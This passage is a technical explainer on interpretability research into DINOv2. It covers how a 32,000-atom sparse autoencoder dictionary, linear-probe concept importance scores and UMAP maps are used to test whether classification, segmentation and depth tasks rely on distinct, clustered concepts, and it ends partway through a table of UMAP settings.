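# How task-specific concepts are organised in the representation space of vision models

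## Vision models, downstream tasks and concept dictionaries

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers. Some of the most widely used vision models learn from images alone, without human labels. Small add-on programs can use the numbers from one such model for quite different tasks, such as classifying a picture, marking out the objects in it, or estimating how far each part of the scene is from the camera. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how the numbers are organised so that this works. One way to find out is to break the numbers down into thousands of recurring patterns, or concepts, and then check which concepts each task depends on and whether those concepts lie close together.

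Fel, Wang and colleagues carried out the main study of this question, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2026), on DINOv2, a model Meta released in 2023. They built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts and compared how three tasks use it.

### How DINOv2 represents an image

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a type of network that starts by cutting an image into a grid of square patches. Its patches are 14 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a token, which is a vector of 768 numbers. The version in the study, DINOv2-B with registers, adds five tokens that belong to no patch. One is the cls token (short for "class"), which gathers information about the whole image, and the other four are register tokens, which also serve global processing. An image becomes 261 tokens of 768 numbers each, about 200,000 numbers in all.

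The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with weighted averages of information from the other tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Because attention mixes information between tokens, a token that began as a patch of grass can end up carrying information about the rabbit next to it, so a token's position in the grid is a poor guide to what its numbers represent.

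The 768 numbers can also be treated as coordinates, so each token is a point in a 768-dimensional space. This is the model's representation space, where concepts are said to "lie together".

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the DINOv2 family of models on 142 million images with two objectives, neither of which needs labels. For the image-level objective, they gave different crops of the same image to two networks, a student and a teacher. Each network converts its cls token into scores over learned reference patterns, called prototypes. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher by minimising −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and student's scores after rescaling to probabilities. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The patch-level objective does the same with patch tokens, except that some patches are masked in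 the student's input and the student has to match the teacher's scores for those patches. DINOv2-B is one of the smaller models in the family, which Oquab and colleagues trained to imitate the largest one, with 1.1 billion parameters.

The two training objectives help different tasks to different degrees. When Oquab and colleagues left out the masked-patch objective, the segmentation score (for marking out objects) fell from 47.1 to 44.2, while ImageNet classification accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%. Some separation between tasks may therefore come from training, but this experiment doesn't show where in the representation space the information ends up.

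"Without labels" also needs a small qualification. An automatic search selected the 142 million images from 1.2 billion web images because they resembled pictures in existing curated datasets, including ImageNet. The search used no labels, but it favoured the kinds of picture that ImageNet contains.

### Three tasks on the same frozen features

To use DINOv2 for a task, researchers usually freeze it (keep its weights fixed) and train a linear probe on its output. A linear probe is a matrix of weights with one row per possible answer. It scores each answer by multiplying the numbers in the token by the weights in that answer's row and adding up the results. If A is the matrix of tokens and W the matrix of weights, the scores are Y = AWᵀ, and the highest score gives the prediction. Because the probe can only compute weighted sums of what the tokens already contain, if it performs well, the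 information was present in the frozen model in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The study used three such probes.

Classification assigns the whole image one of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet-1k dataset. The classifier's input is the average of the patch tokens concatenated with the cls token. Oquab and colleagues report 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe on a model of this size. The concatenated input has 1,536 numbers, but the general notation in Fel and colleagues gives each output 768 weights, so any score for how much classification depends on a concept also depends on how the two halves of the input are handled.

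**Segmentation** means labelling each region of an image with the kind of thing it shows. The probe here is trained on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which people have labelled the objects. It applies the same weights to every patch token separately.

**Depth estimation** means predicting, from a single image, how far away each part of the scene is. The study's probe uses the NYU depth dataset and sorts depth into 256 bins. A linear normalisation then rescales the 256 scores. Binning turns a continuous quantity into a choice among classes, so the depth probe has the same form as the other two, with one row of weights per class.

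Training a linear transform on frozen patch outputs is a standard way to probe for segmentation and depth. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on DINOv2's successor, describes this method and lists a root mean squared error of 0.372 on the NYU depth data for the largest DINOv2 model.

Oquab and colleagues chose a linear probe for simplicity and reproducibility, while granting that the classes may not be linearly separable. The probe does miss something, since fine-tuning the largest model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%. For classification at least, the frozen features still hold most of what the task needs. However, "segmentation" in the study means one linear probe on one dataset, and a different dataset or a more elaborate probe might rely on other concepts.

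### Why single neurons make poor concepts

Here, a neuron is one of the 768 coordinates of a token. In the preprint version of the study, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why the obvious way to look for concepts, checking which images give each neuron a high value, works badly.

Neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. A high activation therefore does not show which of these patterns is in the image.

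Neurons also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If the representation space and the probe's weights were both rotated by a rotation matrix R, every neuron would respond to something else, but the probe's predictions would stay the same because its scores would not change: (AR)(WR)ᵀ = ARRᵀWᵀ = AWᵀ. A linear probe therefore cannot rely on properties of the individual axes.

Finally, one concept per neuron would cap the number of concepts at 768. A linear probe separates the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k fairly well, and other tasks need further concepts, such as textures, shadows and edges.

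The concepts the study found are spread over many neurons. Fel and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer score, which is 1 for a vector that uses a single neuron and about 0.2 for a comparable random vector. Their concepts scored slightly above random vectors and far below 1. This is weaker support than it looks, because the method builds each concept by averaging real activations, and such an average was always unlikely to involve just one neuron.

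### The Linear Representation Hypothesis

If concepts are not neurons, the usual next guess is that they are directions in the representation space. The Linear Representation Hypothesis makes this guess precise. It starts from a dictionary D, which is a list of c vectors called atoms, each with d numbers (768 here) and each of length 1. Every atom stands for one concept. The hypothesis then says that a token a is a weighted sum of atoms, a = zD, where z lists how much of each atom is present. Researchers call z the token's code. Fel and colleagues state three conditions:

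1. **More atoms than dimensions** (c ≫ d). The model represents many more concepts than it has neurons.
2. **Near-orthogonal atoms.** The cosine similarity of two atoms measures how closely their directions agree: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. No two atoms may have a cosine similarity above some small number ε, ignoring the sign.
3. **Few atoms active at once.** At most k entries of z are non-zero, where k is far smaller than c.

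The conditions depend on one another. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model with more than 768 concepts therefore needs overlapping directions, and the overlaps cause errors when a concept is measured. If a token is made of two atoms, a = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂, measuring the first concept by taking the dot product of the token with D₁ gives z₁ + z₂(D₁·D₂), so a cosine similarity of 0.05 adds 5% of the second concept to the reading of the first. With eight active atoms of equal strength, the worst case is seven such errors, or 35%. With hundreds of active atoms, the reading could be useless. That is why the hypothesis requires few active atoms per token if there are many atoms overall.

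The second condition is hard to reconcile with the idea that a task's concepts lie together, because atoms that are nearly at right angles to one another cannot be close neighbours. Finding tight groups of atoms would therefore be evidence against the strict hypothesis. Fel and colleagues use the hypothesis as a working baseline for deciding what to compute, and they eventually propose an alternative in which concepts are regions of the space (covered in a later section).

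### The DINOv2 dictionary

What it tells them to compute is a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns one from examples. It has two parts. The encoder takes a token, multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets most of the results to zero, which leaves a code with a few positive entries. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary to rebuild the token. Training changes both parts to make the rebuilt tokens as close as possible to the originals:

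min ‖A − ZD‖² subject to Z ≥ 0, few non-zero entries per row of Z, and every atom inside the convex hull of A.

Here Z stacks the codes of all the tokens. An SAE assumes the first and third conditions of the Linear Representation Hypothesis, since the researcher fixes the number of atoms and how many can be active. Nothing in the formula encourages the atoms to be orthogonal.

| Setting | Value in the study |
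|---|---|
| Model | DINOv2-B with 4 registers |
| Tokens per image | 261 (256 patch, 1 cls, 4 register) |
| Numbers per token | 768 |
| Atoms in the dictionary | 32,000 |
| Active atoms per token | 8 on average |
| Points standing in for real activations | 128,000 centroids |
| Images | about 1.4 million from ImageNet-1k, with augmentation |
| Training | 50 passes over the data |
| Variance reconstructed | over 88% |

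The dictionary has about 42 atoms for every dimension, and a token uses eight atoms on average, or one in every 4,000 in the dictionary. The number varies between tokens because a step called BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens rather than a fixed number for each token. The paper's formula, however, shows eight as a cap on each token.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a string pulled tight around them. Computing the hull for hundreds of millions of tokens is infeasible, so Fel and colleagues sorted the tokens into 128,000 clusters, took the average of each (its centroid) and made every atom a weighted average of centroids. The study's equations apply this rule strictly, but its discussion section refers to a relaxed variant that lets each atom sit a small, bounded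 distance outside the hull.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the constraint. An ordinary SAE can place atoms in directions far from any real activation, and two training runs on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries. Keeping atoms within the hull mostly fixes both problems with little loss in reconstruction. In a test on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, the relaxed variant reconstructed 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for a common type of ordinary SAE.

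It also changes the geometry. In the same test, coherence (how similar the atoms are to one another) was 0.97 for the relaxed variant and 0.73 for the ordinary SAE. Stable rank, a rough count of the directions over which the atoms spread, was 5.9 and 141.6, respectively. The test used a much smaller dictionary than the main study, so the figures may not carry over. Still, they suggest that this method produces more crowded atoms regardless of the model's internal structure, so a group of similar atoms is informative only if it is tighter than other groups from the same dictionary.

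### What the missing share could contain

The dictionary reconstructs over 88% of the variance, leaving up to 12% missing. If E is the part of the tokens that the dictionary does not reconstruct, the probe's scores are Y = ZDWᵀ + EWᵀ. Any analysis in terms of concepts covers only the first term.

Whether this matters depends on what E contains, and variance is a poor guide to that. Variance measures how much the values vary, averaged over tokens, so a rare or faint pattern adds very little to it. A probe can still give such a pattern large weights. Examples could include small distant objects or slight brightness changes that help with estimating depth.

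The dictionary could reconstruct the cls token badly with little effect on the overall 88%, because it is only one of 261 tokens, yet it supplies half of the classifier's input. A dictionary that reconstructs well on average can also lose more of what one task needs than of what another needs. Giving each probe the reconstructed tokens instead of the real ones and measuring the loss in accuracy would test this directly.

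If classification involves more of the 32,000 atoms than the other tasks do, the choice of images may be part of the reason. The dictionary comes from ImageNet photographs, the classification task uses ImageNet classes, and the model's training images leaned towards ImageNet, while segmentation and depth use scenes from other datasets.

### Three claims about specialisation

Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 shows "functional specialization", a division of labour in which different concepts serve different tasks. In a blog post about the work, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the tasks involve distinct regions of the dictionary, "often with minimal overlap". Phrases like these combine several claims that can be true or false separately:

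- **(a)** Tasks use different concepts.
- **(b)** Each task's concepts lie together in the representation space.
- **(c)** Removing a task's concepts harms that task and spares the others.

Claim (a) is about which atoms matter to which probe, and testing it requires a score for how much each concept contributes to a task. Either claim could hold without the other. Segmentation might use 100 atoms that no other task uses, with those atoms scattered across the space at right angles to one another, so that (a) holds but (b) doesn't. If all three tasks instead relied on the same tight cluster of atoms, (b) would hold because each task's concepts would lie together, but (a) would fail because no task would have atoms of its own.

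Claim (c) is the strongest, and neither of the others guarantees it. With a frozen linear probe, removing atom Dᵢ from a token lowers the score of answer j by zᵢ(Dᵢ·wⱼ), where wⱼ is that answer's row of weights. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict, because a prediction changes only when a different answer gets the highest score. The probe may still answer correctly using evidence from other atoms.

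Claim (b) makes this more likely. If a task's atoms point in similar directions, removing a few leaves close substitutes, and performance on the task may hardly drop. Removing the whole group takes out most of a shared direction, which can damage any other task whose weights point partly the same way. Evidence that a task's concepts are different and close together therefore cannot replace an experiment that removes them.

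## How a concept's importance to a task is calculated

Researchers have to define what it means for a task to "use" a concept before they can ask whether tasks use different concepts. This is fairly easy with a linear probe, because its scores are weighted sums, which split exactly into one part per concept. Fel and colleagues base their importance score on this split.

### Deriving the score

Substituting the dictionary's approximation of the tokens, A ≈ ZD, into the probe's formula, Y = AWᵀ, gives

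Y ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ) = ZW′, where W′ = DWᵀ.

This only regroups a multiplication, so the probe does not need retraining. The new matrix W′ has one row per concept and one column per output (a class or a depth bin), so it is 32,000 by 1,000 for ImageNet classification. Its entry W′ᵢⱼ = Dᵢ·wⱼ, the dot product of atom i with the weights of output j, is the concept's alignment with that output. It measures how much the output's score rises when the token contains one more unit of the concept. A negative alignment means the concept counts as evidence against that output.

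For a single token with code z, the score of output j is z₁W′₁ⱼ + z₂W′₂ⱼ + … and so on through the dictionary. Each term is one concept's contribution, and on average only eight terms are non-zero. To describe a whole dataset, Fel and colleagues average over tokens. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E(Yⱼ) ≈ Σᵢ E(Zᵢ)W′ᵢⱼ,

where E(Zᵢ) is the mean activation of concept i. The importance of concept i for output j is its own term, φᵢⱼ = E(Zᵢ) × W′ᵢⱼ. The study writes the score more compactly as φ = E(Z)W′, but that matrix product adds up all the concepts and leaves one number per output. The scores for individual concepts are the terms before the addition.

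A concept's mean activation is the share of tokens in which it is active multiplied by its average strength when active. A concept with strength 5 in 1% of tokens therefore has the same mean as one with strength 0.1 in half of them. Fel and colleagues found that rarely active concepts in DINOv2 tend to be stronger when active, so the two factors partly offset each other.

### A worked example

Suppose the representation space has two dimensions, the dictionary has three atoms, and a probe has two outputs, a and b, with weights (2, 0) and (0, 1).

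| Concept | Atom | Mean code | Alignment with a | Contribution to a | Alignment with b | Contribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | | 0.44 | | 0.56 |

The totals can be checked without the concepts. The mean token is 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.22, 0.56), and multiplying it by the two rows of weights gives the same totals, 0.44 and 0.56.

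Concept 3 ranks highest for output a because it is twice as active as concept 1, even though concept 1 is better aligned with a. Concept 3 also contributes to b. If a and b belonged to different tasks, the tasks would share concept 3, and how much they overlapped would depend on the researcher's threshold for calling a concept important.

### Why several attribution methods agree

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, and researchers developed most of them to find important pixels. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, applied them to concepts by treating a code as the input. With a linear read-out, four of these methods rank concepts in the same order as the contributions zᵢW′ᵢⱼ:

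- **Gradient × input** multiplies each concept's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. For a linear probe the gradient is W′ᵢⱼ, so the result is exactly the contribution.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, usually a code of all zeros, to the actual code, and then multiplies by the activation. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere on the path, so averaging changes nothing.
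- **Occlusion** sets one concept to zero and records how far the output falls. The other terms stay the same, so the fall equals the missing term.
- **RISE** multiplies all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 many times over, and averages the output with the concept in question kept at full strength. Every other concept survives at half strength on average, so the result is half the total plus half the concept's own contribution, plus any constant in the probe.

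Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion agree when the gradient is constant because they share a form. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) wrote each method as an input multiplied by some average of the gradient, and every way of averaging a constant gradient gives the same result.

The derivation by Fel, Boutin and colleagues has an extra factor of ½ in the result for integrated gradients, which appears to be a mistake. Ancona and colleagues point out that the contributions from integrated gradients must add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, and here they do so only without the ½. Halving every score does not change the ranking.

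Some methods use the gradient without multiplying it by the activation. Saliency uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Both give the alignment W′ᵢⱼ as the importance, so they would rank concept 1 first for output a in the example. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies, which is zero for every concept because the gradient is constant.

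Ancona and colleagues explain the difference between a gradient and a contribution with a model that predicts capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so an extra dollar there adds more capital. But for someone with 1,000 dollars in the first and 50 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 dollars and the second 500. Both are correct but measure different things, and the contribution is better for finding which concepts a task currently relies on.

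### What the optimality theorem proves

Fel and colleagues justify their score with a result they cite as Theorem 3 of the 2023 paper, where it appears as two theorems. Both concern faithfulness, meaning how well the scores predict what happens to the output when someone removes concepts. The paper adapts three measures of it:

1. **Deletion** removes concepts one at a time, the highest-scoring first, by setting their activations to zero. It records the output after each step and takes the area under the resulting curve. A lower area is better, since a good ranking brings the output down quickly.
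2. **Insertion** starts from an empty code and adds concepts back, the most important first. A higher area is better.
3. **μFidelity** removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size. It then computes the correlation between the total importance of each set and the fall in the output. A perfect score is 1.

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are provably optimal on all three measures when the read-out is linear. For μFidelity, this is because removing a set of concepts from a weighted sum lowers the output by exactly the sum of their contributions, so the two quantities being correlated differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

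Deletion and insertion require choosing which n concepts to remove or add at each step. Because the contributions don't interact, the best n concepts are those with the n largest contributions, so the best set of n + 1 contains the best set of n. The paper proves this with matroids, mathematical structures on which choosing the best remaining item at each step gives the best total. In the worked example, deleting by contribution takes output a from 0.44 to 0.20 and then to 0. Deleting by alignment takes it to 0.24 and then to 0, which leaves a larger area under the curve.

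Fel and colleagues conclude that E(Z)W′ is the "canonical measure" of importance. The theorems support something narrower, for three reasons.

Deletion, insertion and μFidelity don't single out one score, because any method that puts the concepts in the same order does equally well on deletion and insertion, and μFidelity allows any rescaling or constant shift. These differences matter if a researcher wants to count how many concepts a task uses. In the example, RISE gives concept 2 a score of 0.22 for output a, although concept 2 contributes nothing to that output. A better reason than these metrics to prefer E(Z)W′ is that its terms add up to the mean output of the reconstructed tokens.

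The proofs also concern one output at a time. They extend to averages over tokens if the measure is the mean score, but they don't cover accuracy or a single ranking for a task with many outputs.

The proofs rely only on the read-out being linear, so they would hold even for a dictionary of meaningless atoms. They show that the score is optimal, which is not evidence that the model uses the concepts.

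### Earlier scores: TCAV and Sobol indices

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the first widely used importance score for concepts, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two groups, and the vector at right angles to its boundary, v, represents the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept on image x is the directional derivative

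S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) holds the activations and hₖ turns them into the score of class k. It measures how fast the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly towards the concept. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets out, the TCAV score is then the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives because they have no natural unit, but this discards their sizes. With a linear probe, the derivative is v·wₖ for every image, so the share of images with a positive derivative is either 0 or 1, and TCAV can't rank the concepts that score 1. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds that a large derivative shows only that the gradient points towards the concept, and doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to the decision.

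Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, had a different objection, that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and more so the further a layer is from the output. They extracted concepts from image crops with non-negative matrix factorisation, which plays the role of the sparse autoencoder here, and scored them with total Sobol indices, borrowed from the statistics of sensitivity analysis. The procedure multiplies each concept's activation by a random number between 0 and 1 and watches the output vary. In symbols,

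Sᵢ = E[ Var(g(u ⊙ M) | M₋ᵢ) ] / Var(g(u ⊙ M)),

where u is the code, M the list of random multipliers and g the rest of the network, including the step that rebuilds the activations. The numerator fixes the multipliers of all concepts except i, measures how much the output still varies, and averages that over many settings of the others. The index therefore includes concept i's interactions with other concepts, which a single derivative can't capture.

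*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Sobol indices gave better estimates of importance in both deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images. *FACE* (2025), a more recent method for extracting concepts, scores their importance with total Sobol indices instead of TCAV and approximates the variances with the Jansen estimator, a standard formula.

For a linear probe, the variance that a concept causes is proportional to the square of its contribution cᵢ, so its Sobol index is cᵢ² / Σⱼcⱼ². Squaring removes the sign, so equally strong evidence for and against a class receives the same index. Sobol indices are therefore not on the list of optimal methods for a linear read-out, although they are the more careful choice for a deep network.

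The table shows what each method would give for output a in the worked example if we treat the three mean codes as the code of one token.

| Method | Result for a linear read-out | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion | contribution cᵢ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| RISE | ½(total + cᵢ) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | alignment only | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
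| TCAV | 1 if alignment is positive, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | cᵢ² / Σⱼcⱼ² | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

### Scores in work from 2025 and 2026

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give each concept two directions. The encoding direction is the one along which the network writes the concept into a token, and the decoding direction is the one that reads out how much of the concept is there. They need both to calculate a contribution. The contribution of concept i in patch p to class c is

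(w_c · sᵢ) × (v_p,i − v_base,i),

where w_c is the class's weight vector, sᵢ the encoding direction, v_p,i the amount that the decoding direction reads in the patch, and v_base,i the amount in a baseline patch.

This has the same structure as the score for DINOv2. The atom Dᵢ acts as the encoding direction, the autoencoder's encoder measures how strongly each concept is present, and w_c·sᵢ corresponds to W′ᵢⱼ. The main difference is that Fel and colleagues compare each token with a baseline in which every concept is absent, whereas Doumanoglou and colleagues use a point on the decision boundary of all their concept detectors.

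The choice of baseline can change the ranking. Suppose the baseline amount is 0.1 for concept 3 in the worked example and zero for concept 1. Concept 3's contribution to a would fall from 0.24 to 0.12, and concept 1, still at 0.20, would come first. The optimality theorem doesn't help to choose between baselines, because all its measures remove a concept by setting it to zero.

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) uses a non-linear classifier. It represents each image as a graph with one node per concept, and a graph attention network combines information between nodes before classifying the image. A concept's importance is the sum of the absolute gradients of the predicted class's probability with respect to the numbers in its node. The score has no sign and, like saliency, measures sensitivity instead of contribution. In deletion and insertion tests with random removal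 as a control, Hossain and colleagues found that the ranking was faithful to the model's predictions, though with far fewer concepts, as their procedure selects 6 to 16 per dataset.

They also argue that a linear head on averaged node features would give every node the same importance. That is true of their score, because each node has the same weight in the average and so the same gradient. Gradient × input would still give different nodes different scores with a linear head, because it multiplies the gradient by each node's features.

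### Combining scores across many outputs

The formula produces a score for every pair of concept and output, which makes 32 million scores for ImageNet classification and about 8 million for the 256 depth bins. Listing the 100 most important concepts for a task requires one number per concept, but the formula doesn't specify how to combine a concept's scores. The choice of method affects the result even in the small example. If a and b are two outputs of one task, adding each concept's scores gives 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, so concepts 2 and 3 tie. Taking the larger score instead gives 0.20, 0.40 and 0.24, so concept 2 clearly ranks first.

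Summing a concept's signed scores over the classes is a poor way to measure its importance to a classifier. The classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every row of weights shifts every importance score without changing any prediction. Plain gradient descent on the usual classification loss leaves the sum of the rows unchanged, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. After such training, a concept's signed scores would nearly cancel across the 1,000 classes, however much the classifier depended on it. Subtracting each concept's average score over the classes and then pooling absolute values avoids the problem.

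Absolute values also matter for concepts that lower an output. Suppose the example had a fourth atom, (−1, 0), with a mean code of 0.1 and therefore a contribution to a of −0.20. A signed ranking would put it last, below concept 2, which has no effect, while a ranking by absolute value would place it level with concept 1. The case is realistic, since Fel and colleagues found pairs of atoms in DINOv2 that point in almost opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. When two concepts with contributions of 0.20 and −0.20 are active together, their joint effect is zero even though both have sizeable scores.

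The number of outputs affects how many concepts a task seems to use. Fel and colleagues found that classification uses the largest fraction of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth. They suggest this is probably because the classification head has a higher rank. Rank is the number of independent directions that a probe's weights cover, and an atom at right angles to all of them scores zero. A depth probe with 256 outputs covers at most 256 of the 768 dimensions, and probably fewer in effect because neighbouring depth bins need similar weights. These differences in how much of the dictionary each task uses could therefore come entirely from the design of the probes.

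Importance scores from different tasks also have no common scale. Doubling all of a classifier's weights doubles its importance scores without changing which class it chooses. Only a concept's rank or share within each task can therefore be compared across tasks, not raw scores such as 0.3 for segmentation and 0.1 for classification.

### Which tokens and images go into the average

Fel and colleagues take the mean activation over the tokens and images of an evaluation set. For classification, the choice of tokens needs care, because the average patch token and the cls token have separate weights and a concept's exact contribution therefore has two parts:

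φᵢⱼ = E_patch(Zᵢ)(Dᵢ·wⱼ^patch) + E_cls(Zᵢ)(Dᵢ·wⱼ^cls).

A single average over all 261 tokens would give the cls token a weight of 1/261, far less than it has in the classifier. It would also include the register tokens, which this classifier doesn't use. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that fire only on register tokens, where activity is higher than on ordinary patches. Those concepts could receive substantial scores without having any effect on the prediction.

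The choice of images to average over matters just as much. Averaging over a whole dataset gives each concept the same mean activation for every class, which favours common concepts over specific ones. For example, a concept that fires only in rabbit images might have a mean activation of 0.5 in those images and an alignment of 10 with the rabbit class. Over a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, its mean is 0.0005 and its score is 0.005. A grass concept with a mean of 0.1 in every class and an alignment of 1 with the rabbit class scores 0.1, twenty times as much. Averaged over rabbit images alone, the rabbit concept scores 5 and the grass concept 0.1. The dataset-wide average correctly describes the average output but is a bad guide to how the classifier recognises rabbits.

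If the tasks being compared use different evaluation images, a concept may rank high for depth because it is common in the depth dataset, regardless of the depth probe's weights. Using the same images for all three tasks would remove this effect, but it would test some probes on images unlike their training images.

### Correlated concepts

If two concepts always appear together, the training data can't determine how a probe should divide its weight between them. Suppose the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always present in equal amounts z, so every token is (z, z). The weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all produce an output of 2z, but they assign the first concept a contribution of 2z, z, 0 and 5z respectively. A penalty on large weights would select (1, 1), but this equal split comes from the training method and is not evidence about the model's concepts.

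The exact version of this case can't occur in the DINOv2 dictionary, because its atoms have to lie inside the convex hull of real activations, and if every token were on the diagonal, no atom could sit at (1, 0). Near-ties can still occur. A few tokens with unequal amounts of the two concepts are enough to allow two separate atoms, but they provide very little evidence for how the probe should weight them. Training the same probe several times on different samples of the data would directly test which concepts keep their rank.

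Correlations also make it harder to find a concept's direction. Concepts such as car and tree tend to exclude each other in a patch, which breaks the independence assumption behind a common method for estimating encoding directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with three known concepts. The standard estimate was unreliable even when they supplied the true concept amounts, but it matched the true directions when they used only patches that contained the concept. An error in the direction carries over into the alignment and then into the importance score.

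Similar atoms align similarly with any given output, so a list of top-scoring concepts will tend to include concepts that are close to each other. This affects how to interpret the similarity measurements in a later section.

### The residual and non-linear heads

Doumanoglou and colleagues split each class score into concept contributions, a correction for imperfect training and a residual that the concepts don't explain. A researcher could easily do the same calculation for DINOv2 by subtracting the sum of a task's importance scores from the probe's actual mean output. Doing this for each output would show how much of each task the concepts account for.

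The methods no longer agree when the head is non-linear. Suppose an output is the product of two concepts, y = u₁u₂, and both have an activation of 1. Occlusion gives each concept a score of 1, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Gradient × input also gives each a score of 1, but integrated gradients gives each ½. Both answers are reasonable, since occlusion measures how much output is lost without a concept and integrated gradients divides the output between the concepts, and no theorem establishes which is better here. Fel, Boutin and colleagues stress that their optimality result for insertion holds only in the penultimate layer, directly before a linear read-out. In their tests of eight scoring methods on ResNet50, an older image classifier, the scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network.

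The depth probe is linear, but its 256 bin scores are then divided by their total, a non-linear step, before they become a distance. A concept that adds the same amount to every bin's score changes the total and so can change the estimated distance, although it favours no particular depth. The importance score therefore describes a concept's effect on the bin scores exactly, apart from the residual, but its effect on the estimated distance only approximately.

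## Two-dimensional maps of the concepts

Once every concept has an importance score for each task, Fel and colleagues look at where the high-scoring concepts lie. Because 768 dimensions can't be viewed directly, they draw the dictionary in two dimensions, with one dot per concept, coloured by importance. These maps are the most immediate evidence for claim (b), that each task's concepts lie together.

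A flat map has to distort the dictionary, though. At most three points on a page can all be equally far from one another, while in a 768-dimensional space 769 can. Every mapping method preserves some relationships and loses others, so the conclusions we can draw from a map depend on which ones it preserves.

Activation Atlas (2019) popularised maps like these for vision models. In it, researchers at Google and OpenAI laid out activations from an image classifier and drew a picture for each part of the layout. The points in the DINOv2 maps are dictionary atoms rather than activations.

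### How UMAP works

The importance maps use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, assume that the data lie evenly spread over a curved surface inside the larger space, and they rely only on the distances from each point to its near neighbours. The method has four steps:

1. **Find neighbours.** For each point, find the k nearest other points.
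2. **Turn distances into link weights.** The link from point i to its neighbour j has the weight exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ). Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a scale that makes the weights of i's links add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1.
3. **Merge the two directions.** The link from i to j can differ from the link from j to i. UMAP combines weights p and q into p + q − pq, so 0.48 and 0.11 become 0.54.
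4. **Lay out the points.** Each pair of points on the page also gets a weight v, which falls as they move apart. UMAP shifts the points to minimise the cross-entropy between the original weights w and the page weights v, Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]. The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

Step 2 discards a lot of information, and it can give two concepts the same weights even when one has much more similar neighbours. Suppose k is 3 and the distance between two concepts is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Concept A's neighbours have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to it, so their distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives weights of 1, 0.48 and 0.11. Concept B's neighbours have similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so their distances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Subtracting the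 smallest again leaves 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so B gets the same weights as A.

If concept A's nearest neighbours point in almost the same direction as A, while concept B's are closer to orthogonal to B, UMAP won't necessarily draw A's group tighter than B's. A tight group on the map is therefore not evidence against the second condition of the Linear Representation Hypothesis, that atoms are nearly orthogonal.

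### Settings that change the map

| Setting | What it controls | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours (k) | How many links each point starts with | A small k brings out small groups and can break the map into fragments; a large k favours broad outlines |
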